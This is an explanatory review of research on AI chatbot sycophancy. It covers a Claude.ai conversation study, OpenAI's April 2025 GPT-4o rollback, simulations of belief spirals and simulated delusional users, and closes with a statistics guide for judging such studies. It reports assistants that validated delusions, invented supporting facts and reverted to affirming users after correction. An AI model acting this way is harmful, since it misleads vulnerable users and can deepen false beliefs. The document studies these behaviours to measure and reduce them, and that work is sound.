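To find out how common such conversations are, researchers need a sample chosen without regard to harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) drew 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 60% were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the four researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic.

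Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, their value judgments, or their actions. Severe reality distortion meant Claude had confirmed a delusion or given fabricated information.

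It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million, and was the most common severe type. When moderate cases and all three types are included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for those about software development. Sycophantic validation was the most common route to distorted beliefs. In some conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that a user was under surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED".

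The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, they found signs that a user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because many users would never return to report a regret. But classifier errors could also make the figures too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Opus's ratings fell within one severity level of the human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that check is too loose to rule out such an error rate. A user who wrote "this makes so much sense" may also have held the belief before the conversation.

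The rates are per conversation, and Sharma and colleagues could not convert them to rates per person. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether the severe ones were spread across many users or concentrated among a few. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations a week. If the severe ones are scattered at random, about 1.5% of users have one in a given week. If they all belong to people for whom half of all conversations are severe, only 0.15% of users do, but those users would be in far more danger.

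The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued for months, and different people may have started leaving ratings, so the researchers do not attribute it to the new models. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on advice and regretted it.

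### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings like these contributed to the best-known sycophancy failure, a GPT-4o update that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

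Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The results were favourable. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but the company's launch checks did not test for sycophancy, and it went ahead.

OpenAI's account of the episode is good evidence that a company can release a much more sycophantic assistant by accident, and that users' approval in a short test is no safeguard against this. The episode is often cited as proof that sycophancy harms users, but the account contains no sample of affected people, no coding of their conversations and no rate of harm. If the test had also included a few questions about users' certainty or plans, it could have provided some of the missing evidence about effects on people.

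### How a perfect reasoner can become certain of a falsehood

Logs also leave open whether sycophancy could be enough, by itself, to draw in a sensible person. Chandra and colleagues approached this question with simulations. Their imaginary user wants to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure of each. Any relevant fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood. The user knows these percentages, reasons perfectly, and has no source of information except the chatbot. Each of 100 rounds has four steps:

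1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts.
3. In a share π of rounds, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports the stated opinion, inventing a fact if necessary. In the other rounds, it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates their belief with Bayes' rule and carries it into the next round.

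A user who believes the chatbot is impartial multiplies their odds on the falsehood by 1.5 after each misleading reply and divides them by 1.5 after each accurate one. To go from 50% to 99% confidence in the falsehood, they must receive 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones. With a truly impartial chatbot, this happens in fewer than one conversation in 100, because each reply has only a 40% chance of being misleading, whatever the user thinks.

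With a sycophantic chatbot, the chance depends on what the user already believes. If π is 0.5, it is half the user's belief in the falsehood plus 20 percentage points:

| User's belief in the falsehood | Chance that the next reply supports it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 65% |

Below 60%, the replies tend to lead the user back to the truth, but above that they tend to lead the user further away, so a short run of misleading replies can start a spiral. The chatbot's only objective is to support whatever the user has just said. When π is 1, its replies contain no information about the world, and half of the simulated users became convinced of the falsehood.

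To separate sycophancy from plain inaccuracy, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled some trusting users, but at every value of π above zero it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot.

They then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the number of spirals, but the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention, and trusting users spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot even when π was only 0.1. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced spirals. With both remedies, users still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot once π reached 0.2.

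Probability theory limits the remaining risk for warned users. A perfect reasoner who starts at 50% and has an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about once in 99 conversations. This limit applies to the average over all the values of π the user considers possible. Chandra and colleagues caution that even a low rate can affect many people, citing a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

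The simulations show that a false belief can spiral even if the user makes no mistake in reasoning. They can't show how often this happens to people, because the researchers chose plausible settings instead of measuring them. The starting belief of 50% is especially important. Few people begin by thinking it as likely as not that they have discovered faster-than-light travel. Someone who starts at 1% would need 23 more misleading replies than accurate ones, and would rarely mention the idea at all. The model therefore fits doubts about vaccines better than the outlandish beliefs in the logs, where something else, such as mania, drugs or lack of sleep, may first have to make the idea seem likely.

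The loop resembles the one in Batista and Griffiths' rule-discovery model, where the evidence also comes from the user's own guess. The loop is also compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's discounting model, which predicts no divergence on average when users expect the slant, because a few users can go badly wrong even when users are right on average.

### Simulated patients

Researchers can study how assistants respond to delusions without endangering anyone by simulating the user with a program or a script. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) ran models through delusional scenarios of 12 turns each and found that all of them tended to perpetuate the delusions. It concludes that all current models have "psychogenic potential", the potential to bring on psychosis. That goes beyond the evidence, because the users were simulated and the study couldn't test whether the models' responses bring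 on psychosis in people.

Such tests are more useful for comparing assistants. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested several products with the same simulated delusional user. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the conversation, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o. Results obtained through developer access differed greatly from those in the chat interface, as Klem and Peters also found.

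Researchers can also use simulated users to test remedies quickly. In October 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech reported that a single added instruction cut the number of replies that affirmed delusions. It is less clear whether such a fix lasts through a long conversation. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them in Conversation* (Luthra, 2026) tested several interventions, mostly on Claude Haiku 5.5, including an instruction at the fourth turn to be honest. The model pushed back, then returned to affirming the user within a few turns. It criticised the same claims correctly when given them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, which would fit the finding by Mehta and colleagues that chatbots influence themselves most. The samples were small, and an instruction that stays in force throughout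 may work better than one inserted partway.

All these studies measure the assistant's output. A simulated user follows its script or prompt whatever the assistant writes, but a real person might be reassured, take offence or switch to a more agreeable product. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often fails to weaken it. If an assistant affirms delusions half as often, the number of people left deluded could fall by more or less than half.

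### Connecting conversations to what happens to people

Companies could learn much more from changes they already make. A company replacing its assistant with a less sycophantic version could switch users over in random order across eight weeks. Users still waiting would serve as the control group, and nobody would get a worse assistant than they already had. The company could send a random subset of users short surveys about their certainty, sleep and contact with friends. With consent, researchers could also link the users' health records. OpenAI's 2025 rollback took only about 24 hours, which left no time for such a comparison.

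But an update often changes several things at once. The April 2025 version also handled memory and recent information differently. To isolate the effects of sycophancy, a company would have to change it alone.

Log donation would be more informative if people joined before anything went wrong. Suppose 100,000 users agree to donate their conversations and answer a monthly survey, and 50 of them later develop delusions. Researchers could match each of the 50 with four users who did not, but who are similar in age, medical history and amount of use, then compare the two groups' conversations from before the first symptoms. They would have to analyse only 250 people's logs. If sycophancy contributes to delusions, it should be more common in the earlier conversations of those who became ill. The surveys would also record users' beliefs directly, which labelling their messages cannot do.

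Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing chat logs, because the conversations can include people's worst moments. Mehta and colleagues plan to release only the yes-or-no label for each message, which would let others repeat their analysis without seeing the text. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases that ended well. Those cases could supply part of the missing comparison group.

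Following people already at risk would require far fewer participants. Clinics for early psychosis could ask every patient about chatbots at the first visit, record when their symptoms and any heavy chatbot use began, and at later appointments measure how strongly they hold their beliefs. The clinics could then randomly offer some patients an assistant designed to avoid affirming delusions, alongside their usual treatment, while the others continued as before. If 15% of patients would otherwise relapse during the study and the safer assistant reduced this to 10%, a trial with about 680 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

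## Comparing effect sizes and judging a null result

Studies of sycophancy report their results in points on seven-point scales, points of confidence out of 100, dollars, and fractions of discussions. To compare these results, we need to convert them to a common unit, Cohen's d.

### Converting results to standard deviations

The calculation is easiest when researchers publish standard deviations, as Batista and Griffiths did. In their rule-discovery task, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default GPT-5.1 and fell by 20.6 with the version that gave triples breaking the participant's guessed rule, a difference of 26 points. The standard deviations of these changes were 22.7 and 35.9, which pool to about 30, so d is 26 ÷ 30, or 0.87. Dividing by 22.7 alone would give 1.15, and dividing by 35.9 alone would give 0.72, so the choice of standard deviation matters when the groups vary by different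 amounts.

For their live chat, Cheng and colleagues give confidence intervals, from which a reader can work backwards. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people:

standard error = (upper limit − lower limit) ÷ 3.92

standard deviation = standard error ÷ √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

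d = difference ÷ standard deviation

Approval raised people's sense of being in the right by 1.03 points (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). Dividing the interval's width, 0.45, by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.115. With about 400 people in each group, the standard deviation is 1.62 and d is 0.63. Approval lowered willingness to repair by 0.49 points (95% interval for the change −0.75 to −0.22), and the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 1.91 and a d of −0.26.

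This method assumes that the groups were equal in size, that their scores were about equally spread, and that the interval comes from an unadjusted comparison of averages. Adjusting for other variables, such as a rating taken before the chat, usually narrows the interval, which makes the calculated d too large. Rounding could only move the 0.63 to between 0.62 and 0.65.

The group sizes must also be the ones used to calculate the interval. In the experiment with 804 people and imagined quarrels, about 402 people read each verdict. But the estimate of 2.07 points applies only to replies in the plain style, and about 201 people read each verdict in that style. Using 201 gives a standard deviation of 1.64, close to the 1.62 in the live chat, and a d of 1.26. Using 402 would give a standard deviation of 2.3, which is suspiciously large for a seven-point scale, and a d of 0.89.

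Percentages are a poor substitute for this conversion because, unlike d, they depend on how the scale is numbered. Cheng and colleagues also describe the live-chat result as a 25% increase over the condemned group's average of about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the same seven answers were numbered 0 to 6, the average would be about 3.2 and the increase 33%. If they were numbered −3 to 3, the increase would be several hundred per cent.

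### The main results on one scale

A positive effect in this table means that the outcome was higher with the assistant in the second column than in the comparison group.

| Study | Assistant and model | Comparison group | Outcome | Effect (SDs) | 95% interval | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined quarrel | Approving reply, GPT-4o | Condemning reply | Feeling in the right | +1.26 | 1.07 to 1.46 | After one reply |
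| Same | Same | Same | Willingness to repair | −0.85 | −1.04 to −0.65 | After one reply |
| Same team, live chat | Approving, GPT-4o | Condemning assistant | Feeling in the right | +0.63 | 0.50 to 0.78 | After one chat |
| Same | Same | Same | Willingness to repair | −0.26 | −0.39 to −0.12 | After one chat |
| Batista and Griffiths | Default, GPT-5.1 | Triples that break the guess | Change in confidence | +0.87 | 0.58 to 1.15 | Third round |
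| Same | Same | Random triples | Change in confidence | +1.92 | 1.58 to 2.26 | Third round |
| Bo and colleagues | High-sycophancy, GPT-4.1 | Low-sycophancy assistant | Quality of repaired programs | −0.7 | −1.1 to −0.3 | End of task |
| Naveed and Fain | Default, GPT-5.4-mini | Objective persona | Fall in confidence | −0.90 | −1.44 to −0.36 | After each chat |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, single chat | Sycophantic, GPT-4o | Neutral assistant | Effort expected when talking to a confidant | +0.18 | 0.02 to 0.34 | After one chat |
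| Same team, three-week trial | Same | Same | Inclination to ask the AI relative to people | +0.19 | 0.04 to 0.34 | Weekly |
| Same | Same | Same | Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | −0.35 to −0.05 | Weekly |
| Same | Same | Same | Intellectual humility | +0.01 | −0.14 to 0.16 | After three weeks |
| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic, GPT-4o or GPT-5 | Chat about pets | Attitude extremity | About +0.1 | Unknown | After one chat |
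| Conlon and Schwardmann | Baseline, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | No chat | Gap between opposite leanings | −0.22 | −0.28 to −0.15 | After each chat |
| Same | More sycophantic, same models | No chat | Gap between opposite leanings | −0.03 | −0.10 to 0.04 | After each chat |
| Same | More sycophantic, same models | Baseline assistant | Gap between opposite leanings | +0.18 | About 0.11 to 0.25 | After each chat |

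The intervals for Ibrahim and colleagues are approximations based on the group sizes. The last interval assumes that the comparison between the two assistants is as precise as the comparisons against no chat. The figure for Rathje and colleagues assumes a standard deviation of 25 points. It would be 0.13 with a standard deviation of 20 points and 0.09 with 30.

Most of the largest effects come from comparisons with something that opposed the user or undermined their guess. Effects relative to a neutral assistant are about 0.2 or less. The studies also measured different outcomes, which may explain part of this difference.

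Several rows need care because they use different kinds of standard deviation. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between two groups that each moved by about 0.1, so their −0.22 is not how far a typical person moved. They also divided by the standard deviation of all choices made without a chat, which includes the difference between participants who leaned opposite ways. If half of the participants leaned each way, dividing by the standard deviation within each leaning would change −0.22 to −0.25.

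Ibrahim and colleagues divided effects on weekly outcomes by the standard deviation of participants' averages over the trial, and effects on outcomes measured once by the standard deviation of single ratings. Averages vary less than single ratings, so the weekly effects look larger. If ratings from different weeks had a correlation of 0.6, they would look about 17% larger. Each of Bo and colleagues' 24 students used both chatbots, so their effect size uses the standard deviation of the students' differences between the two.

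Naveed and Fain reported an odds ratio of 5.1. Multiplying its natural logarithm by 0.55 gives an approximate d of 0.90. Confidence fell in only about ten more discussions per hundred, despite the large d. For rare events, percentages are easier to interpret than d.

### How many people a study needs

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant effect if the effect is real. For the usual target of 80%, each of two equal groups needs about:

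n = 15.7 ÷ d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the estimate to be significant 80% of the time. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570. With 50 people per group, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 or more.

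Naveed and Fain's opinion study had about 50 people per persona, but each person discussed three topics, which adds information. How much depends on the correlation ρ between one person's results on different topics:

effective number per persona = 150 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

One person's results on three topics are as informative as results from three people if they are unrelated, but the extra topics add nothing if the results are always identical. The last column applies to how often people changed their opinion, which was about 37% overall.

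| Correlation between topics (ρ) | Effective number per persona | Smallest reliably detectable d | Same effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.32 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 94 | 0.41 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0.46 | 22 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.56 | 27 |

Naveed and Fain also corrected for six comparisons between personas. At the strictest step of that correction, the 15.7 in the formula becomes about 24, and the detectable effect with an effective number of 75 rises from 0.46 to 0.57.

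The rates of opinion change ranged only from 35.7% to 38.9%. If ρ was 0.5, a 95% interval for the difference between the hard-sycophantic persona and the default would run from about 14 percentage points fewer changes to 17 more. The study therefore makes a very large difference unlikely, but it does not rule out smaller ones that would matter in a product with a billion users.

Studies can gain power by also measuring the outcome before the chat and adjusting for that rating. If the earlier and later ratings correlate at *r*, the required sample shrinks to (1 − r²) times its original size. The first political experiment by Rathje and colleagues had 1,083 participants, according to PsyPost, or about 270 per group. That was enough to detect a d of 0.24 without this adjustment. Attitudes to gun control change little in a few minutes, so the correlation could well be 0.9, in which case the study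 could have detected a d of about 0.1 with the adjustment.

### When a null result is informative

A nonsignificant result may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. An equivalence test helps tell these apart. Before seeing the data, researchers choose the smallest effect worth caring about, and set limits at that size in each direction. They then test whether the true difference lies between the limits by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval does.

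Batista and Griffiths ran such a test on the default GPT-5.1 and the version built to confirm every guess. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default and 9.5 with the confirming version, a difference of 4.1. They set the limits at half a standard deviation, or 11.3 points either way. The 90% interval for the difference, about −0.7 to 8.9, falls within those limits, so the two versions count as equivalent.

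But "statistically equivalent" means little until we know the limits, and those limits are wide, as they were in the comparison of discovery rates. A version that left confidence unchanged would differ from the confirming version by only 9.5 points, which is also within the limits. If the researchers had set the limits at a fifth of a standard deviation, or 4.5 points, the result would have been inconclusive.

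The null results in Naveed and Fain's two studies differ in how much they rule out. In the email study, the 90% interval for the difference in final grades between the objective persona and the default runs from about −0.10 to 0.16 points. The grader scored in half-point steps, so if we care only about differences of at least half a step (0.25 points), the grades are equivalent. In the opinion study, the corresponding interval for how often people changed their minds spans at least 18 percentage points, which is too wide to establish equivalence within, say, five points either way.

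In the three-week trial, the result for intellectual humility is fairly informative because the 90% interval, about −0.12 to 0.14, rules out effects of 0.2, though not of 0.1. Establishing equivalence takes large samples. If the true difference is zero, a study needs about 17 ÷ d² people per group for an 80% chance of showing that any effect is smaller than d, which is about 430 per group for limits of 0.2 and 1,700 for limits of 0.1.

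Choosing the smallest effect worth caring about is a practical judgment, which statistics can inform but not settle. Suppose 5% of people are so sure of themselves that they regularly make serious mistakes. If certainty follows a bell curve and an assistant raises everyone's by 0.1 standard deviations, 6.1% of people will be above the same threshold, or about 11,000 more in every million. A shift of 0.1 could therefore matter if it lasts, but even a shift of 0.3 may not be worth a company's effort to prevent if it disappears by the next morning.

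### Many outcomes in one study

Most of these studies measured many outcomes, and each additional test adds a chance of finding a difference that isn't real. With the usual threshold of 0.05 and ten unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is usually lower when outcomes are related, as trust and satisfaction are.

Corrections for multiple comparisons differ in strictness. Suppose a study runs three tests at the 0.05 level and finds p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. The Holm correction, which Ibrahim and colleagues used, limits the chance of even one false positive. It multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next by two, giving 0.03 and 0.06. It stops at the first result above 0.05, so only the smallest p-value remains significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Cheng and colleagues used, limits the expected share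 of false positives among the significant results. Under this more lenient correction, all three results would remain significant.

Cheng and colleagues' main results hold under either method. In the live chat, the effect on feeling in the right is about nine standard errors from zero, and the effect on repair is 3.6 standard errors from zero.

Counting results in each direction can also help. Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence with a p-value below 0.10 in 10 of their 30 tasks and divergence in one, the question about coffee. If chatting had no effect on any task, about three tasks would reach that threshold by chance, or one or two in each direction. Ten is far more than that, but the single divergence is consistent with chance.

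### Explanations based on what happened during the chat

A mediation analysis can show a sizeable indirect effect where none exists if researchers randomly assign the assistant but not the intermediate variable, as in the three-week trial.

Suppose a sycophantic assistant makes people feel 0.5 standard deviations more understood, but feeling understood has no effect on their satisfaction with friends. The two could still be correlated because a good week raises both. If each standard deviation of feeling understood goes with 0.3 standard deviations more satisfaction, a mediation analysis would give an indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, even though the true indirect effect is zero.

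Even without this problem, the percentage of an effect that is "mediated" is less precise than it looks. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 41% of the drop in social satisfaction to a narrower gap between how well people felt understood by others and by the AI. The interval for this indirect effect runs from 0.029 to 0.135 points, which is about 15% to 70% of the total drop of 0.19. The total is also uncertain.

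They also report that the remaining direct effect was no longer significant (p = 0.13). But that effect is about 0.11 points, larger than the 0.08 attributed to the narrower gap, so the lack of significance does not mean the gap explains the whole drop.

Correlations with what an assistant wrote have a similar weakness, because a user who is already wavering may draw out more opposing arguments. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared tasks, each additional percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with 0.011 standard deviations more divergence in full conversations and 0.007 in first replies to the unedited opening messages. The association therefore doesn't depend entirely on what participants wrote. But tasks that attract supportive replies may differ in other ways, so the random assignment to a more sycophantic prompt is better evidence.

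### Results that never appear

Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published than studies that find nothing. It distorts published estimates most when studies are small. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and many teams each test 50 people per group. Only about 17% would get a significant result, which would require an estimate of at least 0.39. If journals printed just those studies, every published estimate in the expected direction would be at least about twice the true effect.

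Naveed and Fain reported several null results in their research on sycophancy, and Conlon and Schwardmann reported an effect opposite to the one most experts expected. But null results can be hard to find even within a paper. Ibrahim and colleagues found no harm from the sycophantic assistant in an experiment on blame and perspective-taking. The experiment had 1,099 participants, more than any of the team's other studies except the three-week trial. They describe it in a footnote and don't count it in the abstract's five studies or 3,075 participants.

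Preregistration helps here too, because readers can look for registered studies that were never published. It cannot correct for researchers choosing topics where sycophancy seems especially likely to do harm.

### A checklist for a new study

Suppose the following invented abstract appears:

> We randomly assigned 240 adults to discuss a career decision with a supportive or a critical version of GPT-5.2, then measured eight outcomes. The supportive version made people 18% more confident in their plans (p = 0.03), and feeling understood fully mediated this effect. Decision quality did not differ between the groups (p = 0.41). We conclude that sycophantic AI makes people overconfident but does not harm their decisions.

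1. Identify the comparison group. Without a neutral assistant or a no-chat control, we cannot tell whether the supportive version raised confidence or the critical one lowered it.

2. Look for a manipulation check. The abstract doesn't mention one, so the full paper needs to show that the two versions differed in sycophancy, and whether they also differed in facts, length or warmth.

3. Compare the outcome with the claim. The study measured confidence, and a career decision has no answer key, so the word "overconfidence" needs more support.

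4. Convert the effect to standard deviations. Ignore the 18%, which depends on how the scale is numbered. A p-value of 0.03 means that the estimate is 2.17 standard errors from zero. With 120 people per group, d is 2.17 × √(2/120), or 0.28, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.53. The effect could be trivial or moderately large.

5. Count the outcomes and check the preregistration. If all eight outcomes were equally important and this was the smallest p-value, the Holm correction would turn 0.03 into 0.24. If the researchers had named confidence as their only main outcome in advance, 0.03 could stand.

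6. Work out what the null result rules out. With 120 people per group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.36 or more. If decisions were slightly worse with the supportive version, a p-value of 0.41 implies a d of about −0.11, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.15. The data are compatible with substantial harm.

7. Ask whether the researchers randomly assigned the proposed cause. They assigned the assistant, but not how understood people felt. Confident people may simply be more likely to say that they felt understood.

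8. Check when the researchers measured the outcomes and who took part. A rating taken just after the chat says nothing about whether anyone resigned the following month, and volunteers may not have been facing a career decision at all.

9. Rewrite the conclusion to match the evidence. Here it would read: "Immediately after one chat, people who had used a supportive assistant were somewhat more confident than people who had used a critical one, but the difference may be due to chance if confidence was one of eight equally important outcomes. The study was too small to establish whether their decisions were worse."
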